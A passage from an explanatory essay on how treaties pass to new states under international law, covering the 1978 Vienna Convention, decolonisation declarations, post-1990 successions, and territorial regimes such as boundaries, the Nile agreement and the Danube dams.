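Under this arrangement, a bilateral treaty lapsed if nobody acted, which suited a government with few lawyers. Botswana and Lesotho copied the declaration. Uganda set a single deadline, the end of 1963, for both bilateral and multilateral treaties, and Kenya and Malawi followed its model. Two years could be too short. In 1969 Lesotho extended its review of bilateral treaties for another two years, warning that the extension did not mean it had accepted any particular treaty.

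Zambia's 1965 declaration reversed the presumption by asking other states to treat each treaty as continuing until a legal examination showed otherwise. Zambia acknowledged that it had inherited many of Britain's treaties under customary international law, and that others had probably lapsed. Guyana, Barbados, Mauritius, the Bahamas and Fiji later made similar declarations. But Zambia did not identify the treaties it had inherited, so its declaration is weak evidence of which treaties, if any, new states inherit under customary law.

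Burundi, formerly under Belgian rule, set more conditions. In 1964 it offered to keep bilateral treaties until July 1966, four years after its independence, provided that the other side also applied them, that they had been applied in practice and that they did not conflict with Burundi's constitution. It would regard treaties that did not meet these conditions as void. It later extended the deadline by two years. Burundi was willing to accept multilateral treaties if their subjects were still of interest and they did not require state spending that parliament had not approved.

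Under Article 9 of the Convention, such a declaration, like a devolution agreement, does not by itself continue a treaty. The International Law Commission read the declarations as offers to apply treaties provisionally while the new state decided whether to continue them. Article 27 builds on this idea. If a new state gives notice that it wants to apply a multilateral treaty provisionally, the treaty applies provisionally between it and each party that agrees, expressly or by its conduct. If the treaty is meant for a small group, all the parties must agree.

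Few states finished these reviews. By O'Connell's account, only Fiji, Tonga, the Bahamas and Papua New Guinea examined all their pre-independence treaties, of which there were around 500. O'Connell also advised Bangladesh after it separated from Pakistan in 1971. Its government had no list of Pakistan's treaties and took three years to examine the several hundred involved. Bangladesh was not a colony in the Convention's sense, but many former colonies had the same problem. Although O'Connell preferred continuity, this example shows that automatic continuity could be harsh, because a new state would have owed duties under treaties it could not find.

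O'Connell argued that most new states had tried to keep the treaty system going, and that their practice was generally moving away from the clean slate. He knew of about a dozen recent court cases worldwide that involved succession, all about extradition. In most of them the new state had relied on the old treaty, and in the others it had agreed that the treaty was in force.

This is good evidence that new states valued the old treaties, but it does not show that they had a duty to keep them. Their varied responses to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, suggest that they had a choice. According to the International Law Commission, twelve new states asked to be considered parties because their predecessors had been, and three joined in their own right. One declared that the conventions did not bind it, and many others never stated a position. The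 record for the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims was similarly mixed.

### Why former colonies, and why so late?

Ustor defended the rule to the UN Sixth Committee with the familiar argument that a colony's people had not consented to the colonial power's treaties. Many governments agreed. The *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1974) summarises their arguments, including the point that some colonial powers had made treaties against the interests of the territories they ruled.

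The Commission applied the same reasoning to treaties that lay down general rules for the whole world. Several governments, including Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, asked whether these should be an exception. Ustor replied that existing states were free to stay out of them, so it would be unfair to force new states in. Automatic inheritance would also have made a new state's duties depend on whether its colonial power had happened to join. Two neighbouring colonies of different powers could have reached independence on the same day with different obligations.

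*Separate Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, from a 1996 case at the International Court of Justice, also bases the clean slate on self-determination and consent. But it adds that the principle had several historical sources, and that established nations as well as emerging ones had favoured it at various times. Britain's statement on Finland fits this description, since Britain was neither a new state nor acting for one.

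The strength of the argument from consent depends on how a colony was governed. O'Connell pointed out that, with exceptions such as peace treaties, Britain extended treaties to its territories only after their own institutions had gone through a process resembling ratification. French territories had to promulgate treaties locally. In his view, the territorial governments had taken a real part in making treaties before independence. This weakens the argument where a colony already had its own elected government, but much less where local institutions answered to a governor appointed by the colonial power.

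Other governments thought the Commission should have taken the argument further. If a people can reject treaties it had no part in making, it is not obvious why this should help Kenya but not a region that breaks away from an oppressive state. According to the UN Sixth Committee's report, some delegates wanted the clean slate for every successor state, and argued that some breakaway territories had suffered worse forms of colonialism than actual colonies. The Convention kept the distinction and gave its most generous terms only to former colonies.

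Governments already knew that the Convention was coming late in decolonisation. The same report described decolonisation in 1974 as "nearing its completion", and Thailand's delegate said the same to the UN Sixth Committee that November. O'Connell predicted in 1979 that decolonisation would be "an historically remote episode" by the time the Convention came into force. He was largely right, as even Namibia had been independent for six years when the Convention came into force in 1996.

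Article 16 therefore helps former colonies less than it seems to. Most had already dealt with their treaties through declarations, notifications and negotiation, and did not need it. Zimmermann and Devaney find that the few dependent territories that became independent after 1978 mostly followed the Convention's model. They used it more as a guide to accepted practice than as a binding treaty.

More than a dozen territories that the United Nations still lists as non-self-governing, including Bermuda and New Caledonia, could yet become independent. If one did so after its administering power had applied a guardian agreement to it, the new state would have a stronger legal claim to start outside the agreement than a province that broke away from a member state.

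## What happens when a state splits, dissolves or merges?

The 1978 Convention gives a breakaway province much less freedom than a former colony. Article 34 applies whenever part of a state separates to form a new one, whether the old state survives or breaks up completely. Any treaty that was in force for the old state's whole territory stays in force for each new state, and one that covered only the separated part stays in force for that part alone. This automatic continuity applies to both bilateral and multilateral treaties, and the new state does not have to send a notification of succession, nor do the other parties have to accept it.

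There are two exceptions. The states concerned can agree otherwise, and a treaty lapses for the new state if applying it there would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose or would radically change how it operates.

Under Article 35, the old state keeps its treaties for its remaining territory, subject to the same two exceptions and a third for treaties that concerned only the territory it lost. If Scotland became independent under these rules, the United Kingdom would remain a party to its extradition treaties, and Scotland would also become a party to them.

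### Unions and transfers of territory

When two states unite, Article 31 keeps the treaties of both in force, but each treaty applies only where it applied before. Suppose one state has an extradition treaty with Brazil and unites with a neighbour that has none. The united state has to extradite fugitives it finds in the first state's old territory, but not those it finds in the neighbour's. It can extend most multilateral treaties to its whole territory by giving notice, but needs the other party's agreement to extend a bilateral one. Under Articles 32 and 33, the united state may, but need not, take up treaties that had not yet come into force or that one of the old states had signed but not ratified.

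This rule follows the practice of unions the drafters knew. Egypt and Syria formed the United Arab Republic in 1958, and its provisional constitution kept each country's treaties in force within its old borders. Tanganyika and Zanzibar did much the same in 1964. The two Yemens went further in 1990 and told the United Nations that the treaties of both would remain in effect. The UN lists Yemen as a party to each treaty from the date the first of the two joined it.

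Territorial limits like these are manageable for extradition but would work badly for a guardian agreement. If a member united with a non-member, the agreement would at first cover only part of the new state.

Article 15 applies when territory passes from one existing state to another. The old state's treaties stop applying there and the new state's treaties start, unless a treaty would be unworkable or pointless there. Jurists call this the rule of moving treaty frontiers. O'Connell traced it to Germany's annexation of Alsace-Lorraine after the war of 1870–71, when German treaties replaced French ones. Even there the replacement was incomplete, and Napoleon's agreement with the Pope still governs church law in the region, although France abandoned it elsewhere in 1905.

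The rule decided a dispute over Macao, which Portugal handed back to China in 1999. Sanum, a Macao company that had invested in gambling in Laos, brought a claim against Laos under a 1993 investment treaty between Laos and China. In 2013 an arbitral tribunal held that the treaty had extended to Macao when China took over. Dumberry quotes the tribunal as saying it would be "excessive" to regard all bilateral treaties as too personal to survive a succession. Singapore's highest court agreed in 2016 that the treaty covered Macao, although both China and Laos said that it did not. The court gave their statements little weight because the two states made them only after the dispute began.

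### When does a treaty no longer fit?

Nearly all of these articles include the exception for incompatibility or radical change. Its wording comes from Article 62 of the 1969 Convention, the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, but here the change is the succession itself. The exception might apply if a treaty regulating trade between two planned economies were extended to a capitalist territory. The Macao tribunal accepted this in principle, but found nothing in the treaty before it that depended on central planning.

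It is unclear how much the exception weakens the rule. While drafting the exception, the International Law Commission remarked that the territorial changes in "most, if not all" successions might make a treaty incompatible or radically change its operation. Read literally, this would let almost any new state, or any of its treaty partners, escape almost any treaty. Dumberry thinks a court would rarely accept such an argument, because the replacement of one state by another does not by itself show that a treaty can no longer work. Dumberry's example of a stronger case is a province that secedes, turns communist and inherits a free trade agreement, and even that case is uncertain.

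Governments have rarely used the exception. Neither the Czech Republic nor its partners invoked it when they discussed Czechoslovakia's bilateral treaties. Austria did not invoke it either, although it rejected automatic continuity and had good reason to look for a way out of the treaties. In conclusions adopted in 2008, the International Law Association, a private body of jurists, observed that states sometimes cite changed circumstances to get a treaty renegotiated. The exception therefore seems more useful in bargaining than in court.

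### How breakaway states lost the clean slate

The International Law Commission originally planned to treat breakaway states like former colonies. Its 1972 draft gave any seceding territory a clean slate and required treaties to stay in force only when a state dissolved. According to Dumberry, who reconstructed the drafting, the Commission presumed that a seceding region had taken no part in making the old state's treaties, and knew that secessions often happen amid violence. It also acknowledged that past practice favoured the clean slate.

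The Commission had based its rule for dissolution on unions whose members had kept some separate identity. In 1974 it changed its mind because it no longer saw a need to treat the parts of a dissolved state differently from a seceding province. It put both under one article, which kept the old state's treaties in force for them. A further paragraph preserved the clean slate for secessions in circumstances essentially like those of a colony's independence. The test was whether the region had really taken part in making the old state's treaties.

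The Vienna conference deleted that paragraph in 1978 after delegates from developing countries objected that it seemed to favour secessionist movements. Breakaway regions that the old state had ruled much like colonies therefore lost their exemption.

Bangladesh shows what was at stake in these distinctions. Its adviser, O'Connell, found that calling its separation from Pakistan either a secession or a dissolution would hurt it. If Bangladesh had seceded, it could claim a clean slate under the Commission's earlier scheme, but its claim to a share of Pakistan's assets, including gold, would be weaker. If the federation of East and West Pakistan had dissolved, the claim to assets would be stronger, but Bangladesh feared liability for Pakistan's treaties. The government wavered between the two positions, and outside bodies made many of the decisions for it.

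Article 34 removes this dilemma for treaties by giving secession and dissolution the same result. O'Connell would not have considered that an improvement, because he thought it was nonsense to say that a country like Bangladesh inherited either all of its predecessor's treaties or none.

### The case against Article 34

Dumberry's objection concerns bilateral treaties. The Commission required the other party's consent before a former colony could continue one, because each side chooses its partner. That reason applies equally to a province that breaks away. Suppose Austria makes a trade agreement with a large industrial state, and a small farming province then leaves that state. Austria might have wanted quite different terms with the province, or no agreement at all, but the Convention requires Austria's consent only if the new state was a colony.

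The drafting record suggests that this was an oversight. In 1971 Waldock, then in charge of the draft, included a general heading on new states, and under it he set out the reasons for requiring consent. The 1972 draft moved those reasons into the section on former colonies. When the Commission extended continuity to secession in 1974, it said almost nothing about bilateral treaties, and Dumberry infers that it was thinking only of multilateral ones. The inference is persuasive, since the Commission never explained why Austria's consent should matter in one case and not the other.

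The best reply is that other states need stable treaties. Dumberry quotes the jurist Szafarz, who gave priority to the "interests of third States which are entitled to stable treaties" but made an exception for decolonisation. Austria agreed to apply the treaty in that territory, even if it did not choose the new state, and its exporters may have built factories relying on it. If the treaty suddenly lapses, exporters lose tariff terms, airlines lose landing rights and courts lose the basis for sending back fugitives. Continuity keeps these arrangements in place while governments decide what they want. It also prevents a state from escaping its obligations by splitting up.

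O'Connell made a similar argument in 1979, but he did not think the Convention could achieve the result. He called state succession "altogether unsuited to the processes of codification", because states break up in too many ways to fit a few fixed categories. Poland emerged from three empires in 1918, after war and revolution, and kept few of their treaties, while Canada became independent so gradually that it kept practically all of Britain's. O'Connell wanted courts and governments to presume that treaties continued, and then ask in each case how much the change had disrupted the legal order and whether the treaty could still serve its purpose.

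O'Connell also considered what would happen if every new state inherited all the old treaties and then left the ones it disliked. He estimated that about 95 percent of treaties contained a clause allowing withdrawal, so a new state could have a clean slate within about a year. He expected the remaining 5 percent to cause trouble under any rule.

For treaties with an exit clause, the dispute is largely about who has to act. Article 34 requires a government that wants to leave to give notice, while Dumberry's rule requires one that wants to stay to get its partner's agreement. O'Connell's version seems better for airlines and exporters, and Dumberry's for a new state that cannot find or read its treaties. The choice of rule matters far more for treaties without an exit clause, because a state that inherits such a treaty may have no lawful way out.

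It also matters when a private party sues before the governments have settled anything. Sydygaliev and Greineder, two arbitration lawyers, give an example in *What Comes Next?* (2025). In 2015 a tribunal held that Kazakhstan was bound by a 1989 investment treaty between Canada and the Soviet Union, but in 2020 another tribunal held that the same treaty did not apply to Kazakhstan. Both awards are confidential, so their reasoning can't be compared, but investors in Kazakhstan could not have known whether the treaty protected them.

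### What states have done since 1990

The table compares six cases with the Convention's rules. "Continued" means that the new state took up its predecessor's treaties, "renegotiated" means that governments decided in talks what would happen to those treaties, and "joined afresh" means that the new state joined as a newcomer.

| Case | Multilateral treaties | Bilateral treaties | Match with the Convention |
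|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 | West Germany's continued, and most extended to the east. Germany would have to join afresh any that only East Germany had belonged to. | West Germany's mostly extended to the east. Germany discussed East Germany's with each partner, and most ended. | Closer to Article 15 on transferred territory than to Article 31 on unions |
| Czechoslovakia, 1993 | Continued. Both successors gave notice that they considered themselves bound. | Continued after talks. Nearly all of those the Czech Republic discussed survived. | Matches Article 34 in result, though partners insisted on talks |
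| Yugoslavia, from 1991 | Mostly continued by notification. Serbia and Montenegro did this only from 2001, after giving up their claim to be the old state. | Renegotiated, often through agreed lists of treaties to keep or end. | Matches Article 34 for most multilateral treaties only |
| Montenegro, 2006 | Continued by notification, from the date of independence. Serbia kept its own treaties as the continuing state. | Continued where the other party agreed. | Close to Articles 34 and 35, but by agreement for bilateral treaties |
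| Kosovo, 2008 | Joined some afresh. It is not a UN member, and many treaties have been closed to it. | Kosovo offered to continue Yugoslavia's. Some partners agreed, and others made new treaties. | Weak match |
| South Sudan, 2011 | Mostly joined afresh, but continued the ban on landmines by notification. | No general continuation. The position of many is unclear. | Closer to the clean slate |

Germany departed furthest from the rule for unions. Under Article 31, East Germany's treaties would have stayed in force in the east. But East Germany dissolved itself by joining the Federal Republic, and many of its treaties tied it to the Soviet bloc's economy. The two governments agreed that West German treaties would extend to the east, apart from a few, such as those on allied troops. They promised to consult East Germany's treaty partners and take their legitimate expectations into account,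 but those partners had no right to have their treaties continue.

In its declaration of independence, Kosovo took the unusual step of accepting the treaty obligations of the old Yugoslavia, which had ceased to exist some sixteen years earlier, without mentioning those of Serbia, the state it was leaving. Serbia does not recognise Kosovo, and a claim to inherit Serbia's treaties would have been hard to reconcile with Kosovo's account of its own history.

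South Sudan is the clearest evidence against automatic continuity for multilateral treaties. Sudan had been a party to the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims for decades, so under Article 34 South Sudan would have been a party from its first day. Instead, it joined them as a new party in 2013, and did the same in 2015 with the main conventions on children's rights, torture and discrimination against women. Yet in 2011 it gave notice that it succeeded Sudan as a party to the landmine ban. South Sudan seems to have thought that it could choose which of Sudan's treaties to inherit.

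The notifications from the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Montenegro are harder to interpret. A state that declares itself bound from the day of its independence may be confirming that it inherited the treaty automatically, as Article 34 implies, or choosing to be bound retroactively. The wording usually fits both readings. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice declined to say whether Article 34 was customary law. A year earlier, Judge Kreća, dissenting in Bosnia's genocide case against Yugoslavia, had called the article a proposal for new law, and Dumberry agrees.

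The record on bilateral treaties is clearer. Several successor states, including the Czech Republic and Slovakia, favoured continuity, and Dumberry suggests that Article 34 may have influenced them. Their treaty partners mostly did not accept that the treaties were automatically binding. Many treaties survived because governments agreed to keep them.

### Why accept treaties you could refuse?

A new state that accepts old treaties keeps its air routes and trade terms, and reassures lenders and investors who want to know whether it will keep its promises. Other governments and international organisations have often given new states further reasons to accept these treaties.

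In *Why New States Accept Old Obligations* (2011), the American lawyer Tai-Heng Cheng examines the commercial obligations of Kosovo and Iraq. He does not think legal duty explains much about why new states accept such obligations. In a passage quoted by Sydygaliev and Greineder, he advises lawyers to stop trying to direct governments with "technical legal rules that do not exist". He wants them instead to work out from past cases how governments and creditors are likely to behave, then propose arrangements that restore order and protect everyone with a stake in the outcome. Cheng also considers bargains in which a new government gives up some sovereignty in return for economic help.

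Both of Cheng's cases involved bargains of this sort. Kosovo took on a share of Yugoslavia's World Bank debt when it joined the bank in 2009. Iraq remained the same state after the 2003 invasion, so it still owed the debts of Saddam Hussein's government. In 2004 its main government creditors agreed to cancel 80 percent of what it owed them, in stages and on condition that it followed a programme with the International Monetary Fund. Both Kosovo and Iraq badly needed outside money, so neither government could easily have refused.

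Sloane (2006), in *The Policies of State Succession*, a review of Cheng's earlier book on commercial obligations, argued that its commercial focus could obscure equally important matters, such as self-determination. The same criticism applies to Cheng's later article. Creditors can cut a debt by 80 percent, but it is hard to imagine states negotiating a partial ban on torture. Cheng's account probably explains loans and investment treaties better than it explains human rights treaties, which a new state often joins to show what kind of country it wants to be.

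Existing states have also used recognition to put pressure on new ones. On 16 December 1991, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were breaking up, the foreign ministers of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, issued guidelines on recognising new states. Candidates had to respect the United Nations Charter, human rights, minorities and existing borders, and accept commitments on disarmament. They also had to promise to settle all questions of state succession by agreement, or by arbitration where appropriate. A state seeking recognition under the guidelines therefore could not simply disregard its predecessor's treaties, though it did not have to inherit all of them.

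The Yugoslav republics had one week to apply for recognition. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia did so while Croatia was at war and none of the four could expect loans or a seat at the United Nations without European support. The Community also applied its conditions inconsistently. Its legal advisers found that Macedonia met them and that Croatia still fell short on minority rights. But in January 1992 the Community recognised Croatia and delayed recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to its name.

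International organisations have used admission in the same way. The International Labour Organization admitted new states only if they acknowledged the labour conventions that had applied to their territory. O'Connell credits this policy to Wilfred Jenks, one of the organisation's senior lawyers, who feared that decolonisation would undo half a century of work on more than a hundred conventions. Jenks told O'Connell he believed he could have made the practice general if he had pressed other organisations earlier.

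In law, this kind of acceptance counts as consent. Article 52 of the 1969 Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, but diplomatic and economic pressure does not. Governments may refuse to recognise a new state, and may set conditions for recognising it. Still, a new state with empty reserves and a hostile neighbour has few alternatives, so its signature is poor evidence that it would have chosen these treaties freely.

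It is also poor evidence that the law required acceptance. If new states were automatically bound, there would be less need to extract promises from them. This isn't conclusive, since the Community also asked candidates to respect the United Nations Charter, whose basic rules bound them anyway. But its guidelines treated succession as something to negotiate, and later practice on bilateral treaties did the same. Members of a guardian agreement could likewise recognise a new state only if it joined.

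### The search for general rules

The International Law Association's position has moved in the same direction as state practice. In the 1960s it favoured a presumption that treaties continue. In its 2008 conclusions, after years of studying the successions that followed the Cold War, it said that the states concerned had generally settled the fate of bilateral treaties by negotiation.

The International Law Commission returned to state succession in 2017 to study what happens when a state breaks international law and is then replaced. If Yugoslavia had unlawfully damaged a neighbour's property, for example, would any of its successors owe compensation? Pavel Šturma, the Czech jurist who led the work, did not want a rule that responsibility always ends or always passes to a successor. He proposed draft articles for each type of succession, similar to a resolution that the Institute of International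 Law, a private body, had adopted in 2015.

Many governments and some members of the Commission rejected any presumption that successor states take over the consequences of old wrongs, and in 2022 the Commission turned the articles into guidelines. Dumberry (2025), in *A critical analysis of the work of the ILC*, points out that none of the guidelines imposed an obligation and that at most they encouraged states to reach agreements. Dumberry objects that an injured state could be left with nobody to compensate it.

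Šturma's mandate ended in 2022, and nobody replaced him. In 2024 the International Law Commission decided to end the project with a report on the difficulties and the reasons for stopping, according to its guide to the topic, *Succession of States in respect of State responsibility*. The report took two more years, partly because the UN shortened the 2025 session and the working group could meet only once. The Commission took note of the group's report on 13 July 2026 and adopted the corresponding chapter of its annual report on 28 July, as its *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records.

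An early version of that report, *Draft report of the Working Group on succession of States* (Patel, 2025), explains what went wrong. It describes state practice as scarce, varied and often politically sensitive, with few court decisions to draw on. Members disagreed about whether there was a general rule and whether they were stating existing law or inventing it. They also disagreed about how to treat negotiated settlements, because states often make them, like treaties, for political reasons rather than because they think the law requires it. Patel acknowledges that abandoning a topic departed from the Commission's usual practice and remained controversial among its members, and that Brazil, Colombia, the Czech Republic and the Nordic countries had wanted the work to continue.

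Dumberry sees the outcome as confirming Zimmermann and Devaney's point about treaties, that states prefer ad hoc political deals to fixed rules. Each deal leaves the rules more uncertain, and the uncertainty makes the next deal more attractive.

*The Law of State Succession* (Sarvarian, 2025) is much more optimistic. It covers state practice from the independence of the United States to that of South Sudan in 2011, using archival and previously unpublished material. Sarvarian argues that the subject has a cohesive set of general rules once it is separated from the politics of decolonisation and the Soviet collapse, which shaped earlier attempts to codify it. These rules are meant to guide negotiators, help interpret unclear agreements and decide matters the parties failed to settle.

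A default rule could exist even though many successions since 1990 were negotiated, just as inheritance and contract law have default rules even though people write wills and contracts. But governments would have to accept such a rule when talks fail, and the two opposite awards on Kazakhstan suggest that they do not yet have one, at least for bilateral treaties.

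## Which commitments stay with the territory?

Governments agree much more about borders than about bilateral treaties. When one state replaces another, the territory normally keeps the boundaries set by treaty, whether the new state is a former colony, a breakaway province or part of a dissolved federation. A few other obligations tied to particular places, such as a ban on fortifying an island, also survive. These boundaries and obligations are the main exception to the clean slate rule, and they also survive when territory passes between existing states.

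Under Article 11 of the 1978 Convention, a succession of states "does not as such affect" a boundary that a treaty established. The same goes for rights and obligations that belong to the boundary's regime, such as a right for herders to cross it. Article 12 covers other territorial regimes, and has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph 1 covers obligations for the benefit of a foreign territory, such as a promise to let a landlocked neighbour's goods travel to a port. Both the burden and the benefit must attach to land, and they continue if either territory changes hands.
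- Paragraph 2 covers obligations for the benefit of a group of states or of all states, such as free passage through an international canal. Here only the burden has to attach to a territory.
- Paragraph 3 excludes any obligation to host foreign military bases.

The words "as such" limit both articles. A new state cannot claim that its independence erased a border, but it can still argue that the treaty behind the border was invalid, or that the border violates self-determination. Some members of the International Law Commission feared that the articles would still help states defend disputed colonial boundaries, so the Commission added what is now Article 14, under which nothing in the Convention prejudices questions about a treaty's validity.

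### A state can hand over only what it has

The usual justification resembles a rule of property law. If a farmer grants a neighbour a permanent right of way and then sells the farm, the right of way still binds the buyer, because the farmer can't sell rights already given away.

The Congress of Vienna neutralised Chablais and Faucigny, two districts of Sardinian Savoy near Lake Geneva, in connection with its guarantee of Swiss neutrality. When Sardinia ceded Savoy to France in 1860, both governments accepted that Sardinia could transfer only what it possessed, so France had to respect the neutral zone. The zone lasted until France and Switzerland agreed to abolish it after the First World War. The International Law Commission pointed out that France had taken part in the Vienna settlement, and so may have been bound even without the transfer. But the two governments seem to have discussed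 only what Sardinia could hand over.

In a 1935 note to Germany, France said that treaties of local application "based on a geographical situation" survived a transfer of territory, but that political treaties, which depend on the identity of the state that made them, did not. This distinction is sensible because a transfer changes who governs the territory but not its geography, such as the course of a river.

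The rule that territorial commitments stay with the territory can be hard to apply. When Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949, Canada accepted a condition that barred commercial aircraft from certain bases that the United States leased there. It also did not question old American and French fishing rights in Newfoundland's waters. But it refused to recognise the transit rights that earlier agreements had given foreign airlines at Gander airport. Landing at Gander is as much a use of territory as fishing off the coast, and it is not clear from Canada's practice why one right passed and the other did not.

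### The boundary and the treaty that drew it

Article 11 protects the boundary established by a treaty, but not the treaty itself. Some members of the International Law Commission found this distinction artificial because, if nobody has marked a boundary on the ground, surveyors have to read the treaty to find out where it runs. Other members replied that once a treaty has established a boundary, the boundary exists independently of it. Many boundary treaties also contain clauses on unrelated subjects, and there is no reason for those to survive. The Commission took the second view, but accepted that the treaty's provisions still serve as the boundary's "title deeds".

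Britain relied on this distinction in the frontier dispute between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The 1921 treaty on the frontier also dealt with matters such as diplomatic missions. The Foreign Office's advisers thought the political clauses might not have passed to Pakistan. But they thought that what the parties had already done under the boundary clauses could not be affected, "whatever the position about the Treaty itself might be".

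Britain made a similar distinction over the border between Ethiopia and British Somaliland. An 1897 treaty had cut some Somali tribes off from their traditional pastures but let them cross the border to graze their animals. Shortly before the territory's independence in 1960, the British prime minister told Parliament that the border and the grazing rights would remain in force. A 1954 arrangement for administering those rights would lapse, because it presupposed British rule on the Somali side. Ethiopia took the same position. Somalia rejected the treaty, but mainly on the ground that foreign powers had made it without the Somali people's knowledge or consent.

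Most African governments chose to keep the colonial borders, although many disliked them. In 1964 the members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders that existed at independence, and only Somalia and Morocco made reservations. Tanzania insisted that its treaty boundaries remained valid, just as firmly as it had insisted on its freedom to end Britain's other treaties.

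These governments reasoned that if independence reopened every border, each new state would give all its neighbours a reason to fight. This practical concern has little to do with property law. States accepted the same reasoning in the 1969 Convention, which does not let a state leave a boundary treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The International Law Commission had warned that without this exception the rule could become "a source of dangerous frictions". The burden falls on people such as the Somali herders, who have to live with a line that others drew.

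### Islands, customs zones and fortresses

The early precedents for other territorial regimes come mostly from European peace settlements. In 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, Russia, France and Britain agreed that nobody would fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which then belonged to Russia. When Finland became independent, Sweden, which was not a party to the agreement, disputed the new state's right to the islands. The Council of the League of Nations asked three jurists whether the ban on fortifications still applied.

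The jurists decided that it did. According to the passages that the International Law Commission quotes, they reasoned that the ban belonged to a "settlement of European interests", and that Finland could not claim recognition as a state while rejecting a settlement that concerned its own territory. They did not rely on the comparison with property, and said that states did not generally accept the existence of international servitudes, the equivalent of a right of way.

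Belgium had faced a similar demand after it broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. The Vienna settlement had given the Dutch king obligations concerning fortresses near the French border. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia said the king of the Belgians now had the same obligations. Belgium doubted that a treaty it had never joined could bind it, but in a later treaty it seems to have taken over the Dutch king's position for some of the fortresses.

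Finland and Belgium were small new states, and large powers wanted these settlements preserved, so their acceptance is not very strong evidence of what they thought the law required. The Free Zones case is better evidence because it went against a great power. The Treaty of Turin of 1816 had fixed the frontier between Sardinia and Switzerland and limited customs duties in a zone around the village of Saint-Gingolph. Sardinia at first disputed the Swiss reading of the treaty, then accepted it and withdrew its customs line. France later acquired the area. In 1930 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that France had to respect the arrangement "as she succeeded Sardinia in the sovereignty of that territory".

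The customs zone also originated in the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, so the court may have had only such settlements in mind. But its wording was general, and the International Law Commission found support in ordinary bilateral arrangements too. After Spain took over Louisiana from France, it acknowledged the right to navigate the Mississippi that France had granted Britain in 1763. When Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam became independent, they and France recognised that Thailand kept its navigation rights on the Mekong.

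### How a regime comes to bind everyone

A treaty normally gives rights and duties only to its parties, so it is hard to explain how a regime can be valid for all states. Jurists call such a regime an objective regime. In its 1964 work on the general law of treaties, the International Law Commission considered whether some treaties could create one by their own force and concluded that they could not. An objective regime arises when states carry out the treaty and a custom grows up around it. The 1969 Convention follows this view and makes no exception for treaties meant to bind everyone.

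The Suez Canal convention of 1888, for example, created a right of free passage, and states came to recognise that ships of non-signatories had this right too. A new state therefore did not need to show that it had succeeded to the convention before its ships could use the canal.

Unlike an outsider, a successor state that governs the burdened territory cannot simply object that two other states have tried to impose duties on it, because the treaty already applied to its land. But the clean slate rule might still release it from those duties. The Commission concluded that a special rule was needed to keep the regime in place, and that the precedents were convincing enough to establish one.

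Practice on the Congo and Niger rivers gives less support to the idea that commitments stay with the territory. The Berlin Act of 1885 opened both rivers to free navigation, and some of its signatories replaced parts of it with a new treaty in 1919. The African states along the rivers generally took the position that their independence had ended both treaties. In 1963, however, the states along the Niger formally abrogated the two treaties among themselves when they adopted a new convention, which would have been unnecessary if the treaties had already lapsed. Some negotiators did doubt that it was necessary, but they argued from changed circumstances rather than the clean slate rule.

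### A port lease, the Nile and military bases

Tanganyika challenged Britain, its former ruler, using the argument about what a state can hand over. After the First World War, Britain administered Tanganyika under a League of Nations mandate, and Belgium administered Ruanda-Urundi, now Rwanda and Burundi. This division cut Belgium's central African territories off from their natural port at Dar es Salaam. In 1921 Britain permanently leased sites at Dar es Salaam and at Kigoma, on Lake Tanganyika, to Belgium for one franc a year. The agreement included customs exemptions and transit rights, and a large investment in port facilities followed.

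Shortly before independence, Tanganyika announced that it would treat the lease as void. Nyerere told the National Assembly that Britain's own rights in Tanganyika had been for a limited time, so in appearing to grant a permanent right there, Britain had attempted "something which it did not have the power to do". Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, by then independent, replied that they had inherited Belgium's rights. All four agreed to negotiate, but in 1974 they seemed to have no new agreement, and the port was operating as before.

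The International Law Commission took no side, though it took Nyerere's point seriously. It also noticed that Tanganyika had not relied on the clean slate rule, and inferred that Tanganyika accepted that such a lease would otherwise have passed to it. This inference is plausible but not strong, because governments often choose the argument they think most likely to succeed. Nyerere's argument also has awkward implications for borders, since administering powers had settled those by treaty too. Tanganyika avoided these implications by insisting that its borders remained valid.

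The Nile Waters Agreement of 1929 caused a similar dispute on a much larger scale. Britain promised Egypt a veto over any irrigation or power works on the Nile or its source lakes, in Sudan or other British-administered territory, that would harm Egypt's water supply. After independence, Sudan accepted Egypt's established uses of the water but refused to let the agreement restrict future development. Tanganyika rejected the whole agreement. It objected to needing Egypt's permission forever before building on Lake Victoria, but offered to discuss a fair division of the water. Egypt replied that the agreement remained in force until the states concerned made a new one.

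Egypt's claim fits the wording of Article 12 well, because the agreement restricted the use of some territories for the benefit of another. But the upstream states had Nyerere's argument about the limits of a temporary ruler's powers, and the Vienna conference later gave them a second argument in Article 13 of the Convention, which preserves the sovereignty of every people and state over its natural resources. Sudan's answer seems the fairest of the three, since it protected farmers who already depended on the water without giving Egypt a permanent veto. However, Article 12 does not distinguish between protecting existing use and granting a veto.

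Military bases caused less disagreement. In 1941 Britain gave the United States 99-year leases on bases in the West Indies. As the islands approached independence, the American government decided that insisting on restrictions imposed under colonial rule would expose it to criticism. The West Indies Federation claimed the right to form its own alliances and to decide which bases to allow. Both sides accepted that they would have to agree on the bases' future. Morocco also objected to an American base. France had granted it in 1950 without consulting Morocco, which was then still a protectorate.

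The International Law Commission recorded these cases but did not mention bases in its draft of Article 12. The conference added paragraph 3, under which a new state does not have to keep a foreign base that its predecessor agreed to host. United Nations records show that a conference committee approved the drafting committee's text of the article on 21 August 1978, the day before the conference adopted the Convention. A foreign base can draw its host into another country's war, so an obligation to host one is closer to an alliance than to a right of way. The exclusion does not cover bans on bases, so an independent Åland would still have to leave its islands unfortified.

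### The dams on the Danube

The most important test of Article 12 was a dispute over a joint dam project. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work in 1989 and announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of that year.

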